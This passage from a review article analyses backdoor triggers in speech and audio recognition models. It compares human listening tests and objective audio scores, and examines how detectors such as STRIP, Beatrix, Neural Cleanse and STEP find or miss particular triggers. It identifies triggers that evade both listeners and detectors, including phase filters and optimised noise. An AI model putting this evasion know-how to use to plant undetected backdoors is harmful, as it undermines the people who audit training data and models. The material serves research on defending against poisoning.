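The study also doesn't separate inattention from masking. Dense music can make a sound inaudible even to someone listening for it, and Xu and colleagues used a model of masking to choose the music. Researchers could tell the two apart by first asking people whether a clip seems normal, then telling them what the disturbance sounds like and playing the clip again. If most people now hear it, they had overlooked an audible sound. If they still can't hear it, the music was probably masking it.

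People who might hear a backdoor trigger differ in how closely they listen. A bystander in conversation may well ignore a smooth background noise, so a survey that asks people to listen carefully will overestimate the attacker's risk of being noticed in that setting. Curators listen closely as part of their job, so a trigger that depends on inattention gives less protection against them. Recordings of single words are also more like soft piano than electronic music, because a short word surrounded by silence does little to mask an added sound.

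### Listening evidence for transformation triggers

Some attackers try to avoid the problem by not adding a recognisable sound. *You Are the Trigger* describes this as a separate line of research that uses natural properties of speech, such as the speaker's timbre or the acoustics of a room. The argument is that listeners are unlikely to be suspicious, because voices, rooms and speaking speeds vary anyway, and a listener without the original cannot know how the recording should sound.

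Ye, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Speed Master* that listeners without reference speech would find a speed-change trigger hard to detect, because people vary their pace and many platforms let users change the playback speed. This is reasonable for small changes. But their default is to play recordings at 80% speed, which lowers the voice by nearly four semitones unless the software corrects the pitch. The paper calls such distortion slight. A listener who doesn't know the speaker might just hear a deep voice, but speaker-recognition datasets usually contain many recordings of each person. A curator who has just heard the same speaker at normal speed has a partial reference, even without the original clip.

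Ye, Yan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Breaking Speaker Recognition with PaddingBack* that people would have no reasonable grounds for suspicion even if they noticed the trigger. It adds less than 0.04 seconds of silence, or of audio repeated from the recording, to the end of the recording. The argument is convincing for silence, because recordings often end with some. Repeated audio could cause a faint click at the join, which a listening test might reveal. The paper mentions "subjective auditory tests" and provides a demonstration page, but it doesn't report how many people listened, what they had to decide or how they answered.

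*Modulation-Based Backdoors*, by Cai, Zhang and colleagues (AAAI 2026), presents triggers that impose a regular pattern on the volume or frequency of speech. Thirty volunteers judged whether five poisoned samples from each attack sounded natural. An attack's "natural rate" is the share of "natural" answers it received.

The table sets these three papers beside the earlier listening tests of PBSM and of Yao and colleagues' converted voices.

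| Trigger | Study | Listening evidence | Bearing on suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding at the end | Ye and colleagues, on PaddingBack | Mentions listening tests, without participants, questions or results | None that readers can assess |
| Change of speed or tempo | Ye and colleagues, on Speed Master | Assesses stealth with quality predictors instead of listeners | Weak, since predictors estimate quality |
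| New voice or emotion | Yao and colleagues | Ten people rated clips alongside the clean originals | Weak, since a curator has no original |
| Raised pitch and masked signal | Cai and colleagues, in 2023 | Ten people called five clips natural 98% of the time | Some, for one-word recordings |
| Volume or frequency pattern | Cai and colleagues, on modulation | Thirty people judged whether five clips per attack sounded natural | Some, if clean clips provide a baseline |

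The rate at which listeners judge clips natural has to be compared with the rate for clean clips, as was true of FlowMur's 68%. With only five clips per attack, one unlucky choice of clip could also lower the rate by up to 20 points.

Cai and colleagues describe the frequency trigger in their modulation study as a slight variation in frequency that people can't perceive. But they also say that it works by multiplying the waveform by a sine wave of 1 to 4 Hz. Taken literally, this would fade the speech to silence between two and eight times a second. Most listeners would find that strange even without hearing the original, so Cai and colleagues may have intended a gentler operation.

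"Natural" and "unsuspicious" are also different judgements. A whistle can sound natural and still make a briefed listener wonder why it is there, as FlowMur's volunteers did, whereas nobody would question a robotic voice in a collection of synthetic speech. Telling listeners what a training set is for and asking whether they would keep the recording in it would come closer to a curator's decision.

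## How far do the scores agree with listeners?

Most papers on audio triggers rely at least partly on scores, because listening tests need volunteers and time, while software can score thousands of recordings in minutes. Few researchers have checked whether the scores predict what people hear. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) uses signal-to-noise ratio and PESQ to measure imperceptibility, with the caveat that nobody knows how closely they follow human hearing. A handful of other studies have collected both scores and listener ratings for the same altered recordings, and found close agreement for some alterations and almost none for others.

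### Two measures of agreement

Suppose researchers have a score and an average listener rating for each of n clips. They can calculate the Pearson correlation between the scores and ratings with the same formula that STOI applies to the amplitudes of two recordings. If they plot the ratings against the scores, the correlation is 1 when all the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and close to 0 when there is no linear trend.

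The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks. Researchers order the clips by score and by rating, and if there are no ties the result is

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between a clip's two ranks. It is 1 whenever a better score always goes with a better rating, however uneven the steps are.

For example, suppose a researcher adds a whistle to a clip at signal-to-noise ratios of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 dB, and listeners rate the results' similarity to the original as 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 5.0. The rating rises each time the ratio does, so the Spearman correlation is 1. The Pearson correlation is only 0.76, because the rating hardly changes until the whistle becomes inaudible.

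Neither correlation shows whether a score is accurate. If a predictor's ratings were always two points too low, both correlations would be 1. Researchers often correct for differences between scales by fitting a curve from scores to ratings before calculating the Pearson correlation, as in *Exploring Perceptual Audio Quality Measurement on Stereo Processing* (2025). This makes scores easier to compare with one another, but a high correlation then doesn't support a fixed threshold, such as a claim that nobody can hear a trigger if PESQ is above 4.

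### Speech altered in three ways

In *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples*, Duan, Qu and colleagues (2023) tested several scores on speech before using one to design an attack on speaker recognition. They altered 30 recordings, each 5 to 15 seconds long, to make 90 clips. Thirty clips had random noise, 30 had environmental sounds such as wind, engines, whistling or music, and 30 had changes of pitch or rhythm. Thirty student volunteers compared each clip with its original and rated the similarity from 1 to 7.

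The table gives the Pearson correlation between each score and the ratings, with the Spearman correlation in brackets. The signal-to-carrier ratio is the signal-to-noise ratio with any added sound in place of the noise. The two norms measure the size of the change, so a useful norm should correlate negatively with the ratings.

| Score | Noise | Environmental sounds | Pitch or rhythm | All 90 clips |
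|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-carrier ratio | 0.25 (0.40) | 0.23 (0.42) | −0.10 (0.04) | 0.04 (0.13) |
| L2 norm | −0.77 (−0.93) | 0.09 (−0.28) | −0.20 (−0.10) | −0.31 (−0.37) |
| L∞ norm | −0.67 (−0.92) | −0.54 (−0.48) | 0.07 (−0.01) | −0.41 (−0.46) |
| NISQA | 0.93 (0.84) | 0.67 (0.73) | 0.39 (0.30) | 0.24 (0.14) |
| Regression score fitted to the ratings | 0.94 (0.79) | 0.96 (0.96) | 0.92 (0.91) | 0.93 (0.92) |

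Across all 90 clips, the signal-to-carrier ratio barely predicted the ratings. NISQA predicted them very well for noise, less well for environmental sounds and poorly for changes in pitch and rhythm. Duan and colleagues suggest this is because NISQA's training data contained noise and environmental sounds but not changes in pitch and rhythm.

The volunteers rated how similar the speakers sounded, from 1 (very different) to 7 (very similar). This scale suits an attack on speaker recognition, but it doesn't measure whether a change is audible. A listener could hear a siren behind the voice and still give the clip a 7, because the speaker is obviously the same person. NISQA, which estimates quality, would probably give that clip a low score. Part of the disagreement therefore arises because the volunteers and NISQA rated different things, and the overall figure of 0.24 doesn't show that NISQA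 is a poor measure of quality.

The pitch clips also differ from most transformation triggers. Duan and colleagues shifted the pitch by up to 25 semitones, just over two octaves, and mixed the shifted speech with the original, so listeners would have heard two voices at once. The PBSM trigger instead replaces the original with a version five semitones higher.

In the table, the signal-to-carrier ratio has a puzzlingly low correlation of 0.25 with the ratings of noisy clips. Duan and colleagues report that the ratings rose gradually as the noise became weaker, but they averaged clips with similar ratios, which can show a clear trend even if individual clips vary a lot. The L2 norm of the noise, however, ranked the same clips in almost the same order as listeners did. Both results are possible if the original recordings varied in energy about as widely as the ratio did, from 0 to 30 dB, and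 listeners reacted to the absolute level of the noise. The paper doesn't report the recordings' levels, so a calculation error is also possible.

### A score fitted to its own listeners

The regression score in the last row did much better than the others, but Duan and colleagues built it from the ratings in this study. Software measures how far each clip's pitch, rhythm, timbre and loudness depart from the original. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then learns to predict the rating from these four numbers.

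A random forest can reproduce much of its training data, so the correlation of 0.93 is good evidence of agreement with listeners only if it comes from clips that weren't used in training. The paper doesn't say that the researchers held out any clips for testing. If they trained and tested the model on the same 90 clips, the correlation mostly shows that the model can fit those clips.

The method comes from *Perception-Aware Attack* (Duan, Qu and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study of music that leaves the same doubt. Thirty-five volunteers rated 60 pairs of five-second music clips on a scale from 0 to 5, described in terms ranging from imperceptible noise to very noisy. This scale is closer to a test of discriminability than the later study's scale. The Spearman correlation with the ratings was 0.01 for signal-to-noise ratio, 0.09 for the L∞ norm, 0.39 for the L2 norm and 0.96 for the random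 forest's predictions.

The paper reports errors "during testing" but doesn't describe a separate set of test clips. The random forest's mean squared error was 0.15, compared with 0.86 for the next best model and 1.24 for linear regression. With only 60 pairs, one would expect an advantage this large if the researchers had tested the models on their training data, though the forest may also have fit a real pattern that simpler models didn't.

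Energy still mattered in the music study, although signal-to-noise ratio was a poor guide. When Duan and colleagues removed loudness from the random forest's inputs, its error more than doubled, to 0.35. Removing any of the other three features raised the error to at most 0.19. The ratio probably failed because equally strong sounds differed in other ways. In one comparison, an instrument playing the same notes as the music changed the loudness more than random noise did, yet the model predicted that listeners would rate the instrument 2.23 and the noise 3.86.

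The speech study includes one test on new people, in which another 45 volunteers rated adversarial speech from three attacks. When the original and target speakers had the same gender, the volunteers' average ratings were 5.39, 4.61 and 3.62. In the researchers' earlier tests on smart speakers, the regression score averaged 4.77, 4.51 and 2.75 for the same attacks. The order matched the volunteers' ratings, but two of the three predictions were at least 0.6 points too low. The predictions may also cover a different selection of clips, because the researchers gave no score for attacks that never succeeded.

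This modestly supports the regression score. Guessing would put three attacks in the right order one time in six, and averages give little evidence of how well the score predicts ratings of individual clips. However, listeners gave the best ratings to an attack that Duan and colleagues had optimised using this score, and they rated it higher than predicted. This is some evidence that the attack had not merely exploited the score's errors.

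### Six kinds of altered music

Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) made 18,000 pairs of ten-second music clips for a much larger study, *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*. Each pair had an original and an altered version. The alterations were two kinds of broadband noise, noise in a single frequency band, pitch shifts of up to five semitones, speed changes of up to 20%, and compression, which narrows the gap between loud and quiet sounds.

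Two hundred volunteers listened on their own headphones. At least five people rated each pair from 1 (identical) to 5 (dissimilar). In a separate task, volunteers heard an original and two altered versions and chose the version that sounded more like the original. Each altered version appeared in five of these comparisons, and its score was the number of times volunteers chose it.

The Spearman correlation with listeners' ratings was 0.18 for signal-to-noise ratio and 0.35 for the best existing score. The forced-choice results follow.

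| Score | Type | Spearman correlation with forced choices |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | Energy | 0.26 |
| Log-spectral distance | Spectrum | 0.32 |
| PEMO-Q | Model of hearing | 0.31 |
| CDPAM | Distance learned from listeners | 0.22 |
| Fréchet audio distance with MERT | Distance between features from a music model | 0.44 |
| Model trained by Liu and colleagues | Distance from a further trained version of MERT | 0.65 |

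CDPAM agreed with listeners less well than signal-to-noise ratio did, although its developers had fitted it to barely audible differences. Liu and colleagues describe it as a model from the speech domain, so music was outside its domain. A learned distance may therefore not work well on every recording.

Unlike the forced-choice tests described earlier, this task doesn't measure whether people can hear an alteration, because listeners have to choose one version even if both sound identical to the original or both sound terrible. Every choice was also between two different kinds of alteration, such as noise and a change of speed, so the scores depend heavily on how listeners weigh one kind against another. Papers make the same kind of comparison when they set a new trigger beside older ones from other families.

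The correlation of 0.65 is more credible than the regression scores in some respects. Liu and colleagues trained the model on 80% of the data and tested it on the remaining 20%. They trained it mainly to give an original clip and its altered version similar representations, and used the listeners' answers to decide when to stop. But the paper doesn't describe a separate validation set for that decision. If they used the test clips, the correlation would be somewhat too high.

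During training, the model also received information about each alteration, such as its type and strength. The paper doesn't say whether the model received this information in the test. If it did, the comparison with other scores was unfair, and the result would be weak evidence of how well the model rates a recording whose trigger is unknown.

The paper is inconsistent about the number of tracks, giving 1,000 unique tracks in one place and 3,000 reference tracks in another. Six versions of 3,000 references would make 18,000 pairs, so the researchers may have cut three clips from each of 1,000 tracks. If so, clips from the same song could be in both the training and test sets, which would make the test easier. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers prevented this.

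Liu and colleagues also report an F1 score of 81.2% for distinguishing noticeable from imperceptible alterations, compared with 56.1% for signal-to-noise ratio. They evaluated this against the forced choices, but those choices didn't involve judging whether an alteration was noticeable, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers decided which alterations counted as noticeable.

### Why agreement falls when kinds are mixed

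NISQA's overall correlation in the speech study was 0.24, lower than for any of the three kinds of alteration alone. This can happen if NISQA ranks clips well within each kind but rates one kind much higher than listeners do.

Suppose a quality predictor gives three strengths of a whistle scores of 1, 2 and 3, while listeners rate their similarity to the original as 4, 5 and 6. It gives three pitch changes scores of 3, 4 and 5, while listeners rate them as 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is 1 within each type of trigger but −0.38 across all six clips. An attacker could use the scores to rank strengths of one trigger correctly, but a researcher who used them to compare the two types would usually conclude, wrongly, that the pitch change was stealthier.

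Another score could just as plausibly give the opposite order. A full-reference score may fall sharply after a pitch change, because the harmonics no longer match the original, but change little when a quiet whistle is added. The low signal-to-noise ratios caused by small delays and inverted polarity are extreme examples of this sensitivity to mismatch. *Audio Similarity is Unreliable as a Proxy for Audio Quality* (2022) reports a related problem. Listeners rated recordings from two studios as about equally good, but most similarity scores for a third recording changed, by as much as 85%, depending on which of the two it was compared with. A full-reference score measures the difference from one particular recording, and some of that difference may not bother listeners.

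Scores often agree better with listeners when the distortions are similar and of the kind the score was designed for. In *Assessing speech quality metrics for evaluation of neural audio codecs* (2025), PESQ had a nearly linear relationship with listeners' ratings of compressed speech. Jon Vadillo, who has studied how listeners perceive adversarial noise, said in a University of the Basque Country press release that different types of audio would probably require different metrics.

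The comparison also works only if the "kind" of alteration is defined narrowly. The environmental sounds in the speech study included animals, engines and music, and within that group the signal-to-carrier ratio had a correlation of only 0.23 with ratings. Clips at 10 to 15 dB could get better ratings than clips at 15 to 20 dB. A faint rooster may be more distracting than louder wind. A score is therefore most reliable for comparing strengths of the same sound in the same recordings. In Xiong and colleagues' comparison of seven triggers, the scores are probably more reliable for ranking the three phase triggers than for judging whether a phase trigger is less noticeable than a change of speed.

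### A limit that listeners did not share

Researchers often use a score as a pass mark rather than for ranking. Vadillo and Santana tested the convention that adversarial noise is acceptable if it peaks at least 32 dB below the speech peak. Their noise averaged more than 40 dB below the speech for every command word, and at least about 90% of recordings met the limit.

They divided the recordings by loudness and ran an ABX test with six people at each level. Each person completed six trials, which gave 36 answers per level.

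| Loudness of the original | Correct in the ABX test | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 97.2% | 85% to 99% |
| Medium | 91.7% | 78% to 98% |
| High | 55.6% | 38% to 72% |

Some of the quiet recordings probably failed the 32 dB limit, because the same noise is stronger relative to quiet speech. Failing the limit is less likely to explain the result for medium recordings, where listeners were right more than nine times out of ten. For loud recordings, Vadillo and Santana concluded that people couldn't distinguish the two versions, but the interval extends to 72%, so it doesn't rule out an audible difference.

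The results are stronger evidence against the limit than against the measure. The noise for a word had a fixed strength, so the peak measure would generally give its worst scores to quiet recordings, where people also heard the noise most easily. It therefore ranked the recordings in roughly the right order, even though the limit was wrong. The same two researchers, publishing as Vadillo Jueguen and Santana Hermida (2022), later reported an experiment with 36 listeners and again concluded that the usual metrics were unreliable.

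In a task close to a suspicion survey, the 18 people in the first experiment also heard single clips and judged whether any disturbance seemed artificial or could have come from a poor microphone or ordinary background noise. In the quiet recordings, they reported an artificial sound in 86.9% of the adversarial clips and 14.7% of the clean ones. In the loud recordings, they judged a slightly higher share of adversarial clips than clean ones to be free of obvious artificial sounds. They identified about 94% of the commands correctly overall, so the noise could sound artificial without making the words hard to understand.

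### Limits of the correlations

Listeners disagree with one another, which lowers the correlation that even a perfect score could reach. If two people's ratings of the same clips have a correlation of 0.3, the average of five ratings has a reliability of

5 × 0.3 / (1 + 4 × 0.3) = 0.68

The highest expected correlation is the square root of this, or 0.83. Correcting for that limit would raise the best existing score's correlation in the music study from 0.35 to about 0.42. Noisy ratings can therefore explain only a small part of the disagreement, unless the volunteers were much less consistent than this. They may have been tired, because the two tasks, if shared equally, would have required more than four hours of listening per person.

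With 30 people, the same calculation gives a maximum of 0.96. The regression score's 0.93 in the speech study is close to that maximum, so either the four features capture nearly everything that determines the ratings, or the model was tested on ratings that had been used to fit it.

A score's correlation with listeners' ratings also depends on how much the clips vary in quality. The noisy clips in the speech study had signal-to-noise ratios from 0 dB, where the noise is as strong as the speech, to 30 dB. Most scores can separate those extremes, but researchers designing stealthy triggers need to compare clips that all sound nearly clean. A correlation of 0.9 over a wide range falls to about 0.38 among clips whose scores vary only a fifth as much, if the errors stay the same size.

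In *Assessing speech quality metrics for evaluation of neural audio codecs*, UTMOS had one of the highest Pearson correlations with listener ratings among no-reference scores, but a much lower Spearman correlation. Its scores were nearly constant for some codecs that listeners rated differently. A predictor can separate bad codecs from good ones and still be unable to rank the good ones. Researchers who want to rank stealthy triggers need a predictor that can also distinguish between good-quality samples.

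With thirty clips of each kind, the correlations are also quite uncertain. NISQA's correlation of 0.39 for pitch and rhythm has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03 to 0.65. The data clearly show that NISQA worked better for noise than for pitch and rhythm, but they don't clearly show the same for environmental sounds.

None of these correlations comes from backdoored audio, but they may still apply to some triggers. The clips rated in the speech and music studies contained ordinary noise, everyday sounds and changes of pitch or speed, many of which resemble triggers, and an added whistle sounds the same to a listener whether or not a model has been trained to respond to it. However, neither study included a phase filter, padding or voice conversion, and neither asked listeners whether a clip seemed suspicious.

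Neither study tested PESQ or STOI, although these are among the scores that backdoor papers cite most. *Evaluating Objective Speech Quality Metrics for Neural Audio Codecs* (2025) compares PESQ, STOI, signal-to-noise ratio, NISQA and DNSMOS with MUSHRA ratings, but only for compressed audio, and only 11 listeners remained in the speech test after screening. *ODAQ* (2024) is an open collection of processed audio with listening-test results. If researchers published a similar collection of triggers, with ABX results and suspicion ratings for each clip, others could test any score on it.

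### Where the evidence disagrees

The table lists cases where a score and listeners disagree, or where people heard a sound but did not object to it. Some of the contrasts are relative, since most people could still tell Ettenhofer and colleagues' masked noise from the original in a forced choice.

The *SirenAttack* figures need some caution because the paper reports them as shares of participants and gives no comparable figures for clean clips. Participants may have attributed the noise to their equipment or surroundings.

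| Disagreement | Case | Evidence on one side | Evidence on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good score, but noticed | Noise in command words of medium loudness, from Vadillo and Santana | Most recordings met the −32 dB limit | Listeners were right in 91.7% of ABX trials |
| Good score, but noticed | Noise burst over one word, from Nafez and colleagues | Average STOI was 0.98 | Listeners picked the altered word in 42.4% of answers, when guessing would average 33.3% at most |
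| Shaped to be masked, but noticed | Echo-resistant noise in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* | The noise followed an estimated masking threshold | Listeners called it different from the original 71% of the time |
| Poor score, but rarely noticed | Noise designed to mislead DNSMOS, from Lin and colleagues | Predicted ratings fell from about 4 to about 1 in one example | At least 25 of 35 listeners called each pair identical |
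| Poorer score, but less noticeable | Masked noise, from Ettenhofer and colleagues | Signal-to-noise ratio was 7.1 dB, against 22.7 dB for the baseline | Listeners called it identical to the original in 44% of answers, against 0% for the baseline |
| Audible, but rarely blamed on the clip | Altered command words in *SirenAttack* | 38.5% of listeners found the clips a little noisy | 4.5% thought that the noise came from the clips themselves |
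| Audible, but often not suspicious | Attack sounds near a voice assistant in *PhantomSound* | Most listeners heard the sounds from close by | Fewer than half found them abnormal |

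## Is a trigger that people miss also hard for machines to detect?

A trigger that people miss is not necessarily hard for machines to detect. People respond to how a recording sounds, while most backdoor detectors measure how a model behaves when it receives the recording. Software can easily find some inaudible triggers, and a filter can miss a trigger that is obvious to listeners. The table gives the best example of each combination, where "finds" and "misses" refer only to the software named in that row.

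| People | Software | Trigger | Evidence about people | Evidence about software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Finds | Whistle | Volunteers called the clips clean in less than a fifth of their answers | STRIP and Beatrix flagged it on two datasets |
| Notice | Misses | Car horn after a spoken command | Plainly audible | A speech filter cut the attack success rate only from about 90% to 60% |
| Miss | Finds | 21 kHz tone | Above the range of human hearing | A spectrum analyser shows it |
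| Miss | Misses | No clear example, though FlowMur's noise at 30 dB comes close | Volunteers called 68% of the clips clean, against 78.4% without a trigger | STRIP missed it on two datasets and Beatrix on one |

### An inaudible tone that software can find

The 21 kHz tone is the clearest example of a trigger that people miss but a machine can detect. Koffas and colleagues played it through a laptop and heard nothing, but a spectrum-analysis app on a phone showed a signal at 21 kHz. A data curator could automate this check by measuring the energy above 20 kHz in every file.

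The check would have been especially easy on their own data. The speech came from a dataset at 16,000 samples per second, which cannot contain anything above 8 kHz, and the researchers converted it to 44,100 samples per second so that the files could hold the tone. The tone was therefore almost the only thing in the upper part of a poisoned sample's spectrum. Speech recorded at 44,100 samples per second does contain some energy in that range, but rarely a steady tone at one frequency.

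Removing the tone is just as simple. A defender can use a low-pass filter, which discards everything above a chosen frequency, or properly resample the audio to 16,000 samples per second. Koffas and colleagues acknowledge that their attack fails at low sampling rates, which most speech recognisers prefer, although some public transcription services accept higher rates. They did not test any defences.

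They also noticed a slight click at the start of the tone when they played a poisoned sample very loudly. They thought anyone not expecting the click would find it hard to hear, but an auditor with the clean original might well use it to tell the files apart.

### What the main detectors measure

A low-pass filter works only if the defender knows which frequencies to remove. More general detectors rely on the fact that a trigger has to change the model's answers, and none of those described here measures loudness.

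STRIP (short for "strong intentional perturbation") tests one recording at a time. Suppose a backdoored model answers "off" to a recording of "yes" with a whistle in it. The software mixes this recording with several clean ones and runs the model on each mixture. A mixture of "yes" and "go" would normally confuse the model, so its answers would vary. With the whistle present, it may keep answering "off". STRIP measures the variation as entropy:

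H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i. With ten possible words, the entropy is 3.32 bits if the model finds them all equally likely. It is about 0.11 bits if the model gives "off" a probability of 99% and divides the rest equally. STRIP flags recordings with unusually low entropy.

Beatrix examines the model's activations, the intermediate numbers a neural network computes to reach its answer. A backdoored model gives the same answer to a genuine "off" and a whistled "yes", but the activations usually differ. Beatrix uses a table called a Gram matrix to record which activations tend to be high together, and tests whether the recordings the model assigns to one class fall into two distinct groups. It then gives each class an anomaly index. Lan and colleagues treated a class as suspicious if its index exceeded e², or about 7.4.

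Neural Cleanse can work without a single poisoned sample. For each class, the software searches for the smallest change that would make the model assign clean inputs to that class. A backdoor provides a shortcut to the target class, so the change for that class should be unusually small. If its size is s, then

anomaly index = |s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

where the median is taken over all classes and MAD is the median distance from it. A class that needs an unusually small change is suspicious if its index is above 2.

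### Results for quiet triggers

Lan and colleagues tested the detectors STRIP and Beatrix on whistles at fixed positions, whistles at random positions, and FlowMur's noise, using one dataset of English commands and one of Persian commands. Both detectors flagged both kinds of whistle on both datasets. STRIP failed to detect FlowMur because the entropies of clean and poisoned samples overlapped heavily. Beatrix detected FlowMur in the Persian dataset but not in the English one.

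The trigger that made volunteers less suspicious was also harder for software to find. But the study compares one optimised noise clip with whistles, and these differ in many ways besides how noticeable they are, so it can't show that less noticeable triggers are generally harder for software to detect.

Lan and colleagues argue that Beatrix could in theory catch every backdoor, because it relies on a property that all backdoors share. The English result is a reason for caution, since a detector based on a sound principle can still miss a trigger in practice. Lan and colleagues don't report false-positive rates, so we know that STRIP could separate whistled clips from clean ones, but not how many clean clips it would wrongly flag.

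The low-energy trigger that Zhang and colleagues designed also got past two detectors. Its Neural Cleanse index was 1.40 when the attacker only poisoned the data and 1.59 when the attacker also controlled the training. For STRIP, they show an example in which clean and poisoned samples had similar entropies. They describe STRIP as flagging high entropy, the reverse of the usual rule, but a threshold fails in either direction when the two distributions overlap. There is less evidence that people miss this trigger too. Zhang and colleagues call it inaudible because of its low signal-to-noise ratio, but that ratio doesn't establish that people can't hear it.

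Xiong and colleagues' phase filter, GDBack, is another candidate with the same gap, since they assessed its sound only with quality scores and transcription tests. The target speaker's Neural Cleanse index was 1.71. Several other speakers had similar or higher indices, so a lower threshold would not have singled out the target.

This is harder because the model distinguished 251 speakers. If the sizes of the changes followed a normal curve, about six speakers the backdoor did not target would score above 2 on the suspicious side by chance, so even an index of 2.2 would have been weak evidence. Xiong and colleagues did not test STRIP, Beatrix or *STEP*.

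GDBack also survived filtering that removes an ultrasonic tone. When Xiong and colleagues discarded everything above 3.4 kHz, the attack success rate on one speaker-identification model was still 98.92%, while accuracy on clean speech fell from 98.89% to 13.59%. A second model, which works directly on the waveform, kept most of its accuracy, at 94.13%, and the attack still succeeded 98.21% of the time. Retraining a backdoored model on a small amount of clean speech barely reduced the attack success rate.

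### How STEP works

STRIP works only if the trigger still controls the model after mixing, and not all triggers do. *STEP* combines this test with one for the opposite weakness, since a trigger may stop working after a slight change, such as a different room echo, that would not affect how the model classifies ordinary speech.

For each incoming recording, the software makes 26 altered versions. Fifteen are mixtures with other speech, five at each of three strengths. The other 11 keep the words and the voice but add noise or echo, remove echo, filter or resample the sound, or change its speed. The software then checks how often the model's answer differs from its answer to the unaltered recording. An answer that changes too rarely or too often is suspicious. For example, the model might still label a "yes" containing a whistle trigger as "off" in most of the mixtures. With an artificial room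 echo as the trigger, it might stop giving the target label as soon as the echo changed.

The defender doesn't need any examples of triggers. Two anomaly detectors, trained only on clean recordings, score how unusual each pattern of changes is. If s_B is the score from the mixtures and s_P is the score from the milder alterations, then

combined score = (1 − β) · s_P + β · s_B

β = (1/σ_B²) / (1/σ_P² + 1/σ_B²)

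where σ_B² and σ_P² are the variances of the two scores among clean recordings. This gives more weight to whichever score varies less on clean speech. The defender then sets a threshold so that the software flags only a chosen share of clean recordings.

### Results by type of trigger

The main test used seven triggers against a speaker-identification model. The table gives each detector's AUROC, with its equal error rate in brackets. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random poisoned sample gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of poisoned samples the detector misses equals the share of clean samples it wrongly flags.

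| Trigger | STEP | STRIP |
|---|---|---|
| Steady tone | 99.97% (0.51%) | 99.97% (0.77%) |
| "Ultrasonic" tone | 100.00% (0.06%) | 99.97% (0.52%) |
| Environmental sound | 99.85% (0.31%) | 100.00% (0.12%) |
| Raised pitch and masked signal (PBSM) | 97.34% (8.47%) | 91.61% (14.51%) |
| Emotional speech | 97.65% (6.78%) | 76.56% (29.67%) |
| Musical audio effect | 94.96% (8.13%) | 88.42% (18.97%) |
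| Room echo | 95.67% (7.53%) | 76.23% (30.19%) |
| Average | 97.92% (4.54%) | 90.39% (13.54%) |

Both detectors detected the three added sounds almost perfectly. The transformation triggers were harder to detect, and they account for almost all of STEP's advantage. For emotional speech, the AUROC was 56.61% with the mixtures alone and 94.37% with only the milder alterations. For the steady tone, the mixtures did better, at 99.84% against 89.52%.

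The detectors did equally well on both tones, but this doesn't establish whether audibility matters, because the "ultrasonic" tone may have been audible too. The speech in this test had 16,000 samples per second, which is too few to represent an ultrasonic tone, and *STEP* doesn't explain how the researchers got round this.

PBSM better illustrates the difference between how suspicious a trigger sounds to people and how easily machines detect it. Listeners called its one-word clips natural almost every time, yet STEP separated longer PBSM recordings from clean speech with an AUROC of 97.34%. Because the recordings differ, these results don't show that the same clips would fool people but not software. They are still further evidence against Cai and colleagues' claim that PBSM can bypass machine detection.

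STEP's performance varied with the model. Its average equal error rate was 3.59% on a different speaker-identification network, and 10.6% and 11.7% on two simpler networks that recognise spoken commands.

The researchers also played poisoned samples through a loudspeaker in a meeting room and recorded them on three phones. STEP flagged every recording in which the attack worked. However, the paper gives no false-positive rate for clean speech recorded the same way, and noise or echo might also make a model's answers to clean speech less stable.

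All seven attacks in the main test used a poisoning rate of 20%, far above the 0.59% to 7% used in several of the attacks described earlier. A model trained on fewer poisoned samples might respond to the trigger less consistently, which could make detection easier or harder. The test did not include FlowMur, GDBack or any other phase trigger. The researchers also did not test an attacker who knew about STEP and tried to evade it, although they argue that evading both parts at once would be difficult.

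*SpeechGuard* (2026) takes a different approach to improving STRIP. It adjusts the strength of the disturbance to suit the speech, then tries to clean the recordings it flags so that the model can still classify them correctly. If the cleaning works, a false alarm does less harm because the model still recognizes the user's command.

### Audible triggers that software misses

Most people can hear when a speaker sounds angry, but STRIP's equal error rate with emotional speech as the trigger was nearly 30%. STRIP measures only whether a trigger still controls the model's answer after mixing, and being audible doesn't guarantee that it will.

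The car horn got past a much simpler defence. *Hidden in Plain Sound* protected Whisper with a voice-activity detector, which estimates whether each short piece of audio contains speech. The researchers discarded pieces that scored below a threshold and passed the rest to Whisper. This nearly eliminated attacks that used a finger snap or a hydraulic lift. But when a car horn followed a spoken command, the attack success rate fell only from about 90% to 60% in the worst case.

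The researchers suggest that the program's memory of the preceding speech raised its score for the horn. A person would not have this difficulty. The program checks for something narrower than a listener does. Background conversation also made some triggers harder to remove.

Stricter filtering removed more triggers but damaged more speech. Whisper's word error rate was 1% without the filter and as high as 9.5% with it. The setting the researchers recommend gave an error rate of 4% and stopped most of the attacks. A voice-activity detector can't remove a transformation trigger without removing the speech that carries it.

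### What a spectrogram shows

Inspecting a spectrogram is between listening and automatic detection, because a person still makes the judgement but can see sounds that nobody can hear. The 21 kHz tone would appear as a bright horizontal line far above the speech if the spectrogram covered frequencies that high.

Xiong and colleagues compared spectrograms of one recording after applying each of seven triggers. PBSM, the speed change and the volume pattern were fairly easy to see. The researchers marked the changes from PaddingBack and PhaseBack with red boxes, and acknowledged that these would be hard to identify otherwise. The spectrograms for StealthPhase and GDBack looked almost the same as the one for clean speech.

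A curator would see only the poisoned spectrogram, so this comparison has the same limit as a listening test that includes the clean original. The researchers also made the comparison themselves, knowing which spectrogram was which. A suspicion survey that used spectrograms instead of sounds would better show what an inspector would notice.

Phase triggers are hard to see in a spectrogram because it normally leaves out phase. Another experiment by Xiong and colleagues shows that a model backdoored with GDBack responds almost entirely to phase. When they kept only the filter's effect on phase, the model chose the target speaker for 99.8% of the recordings, compared with 0.3% when they kept only the filter's effect on the strength of the frequencies.

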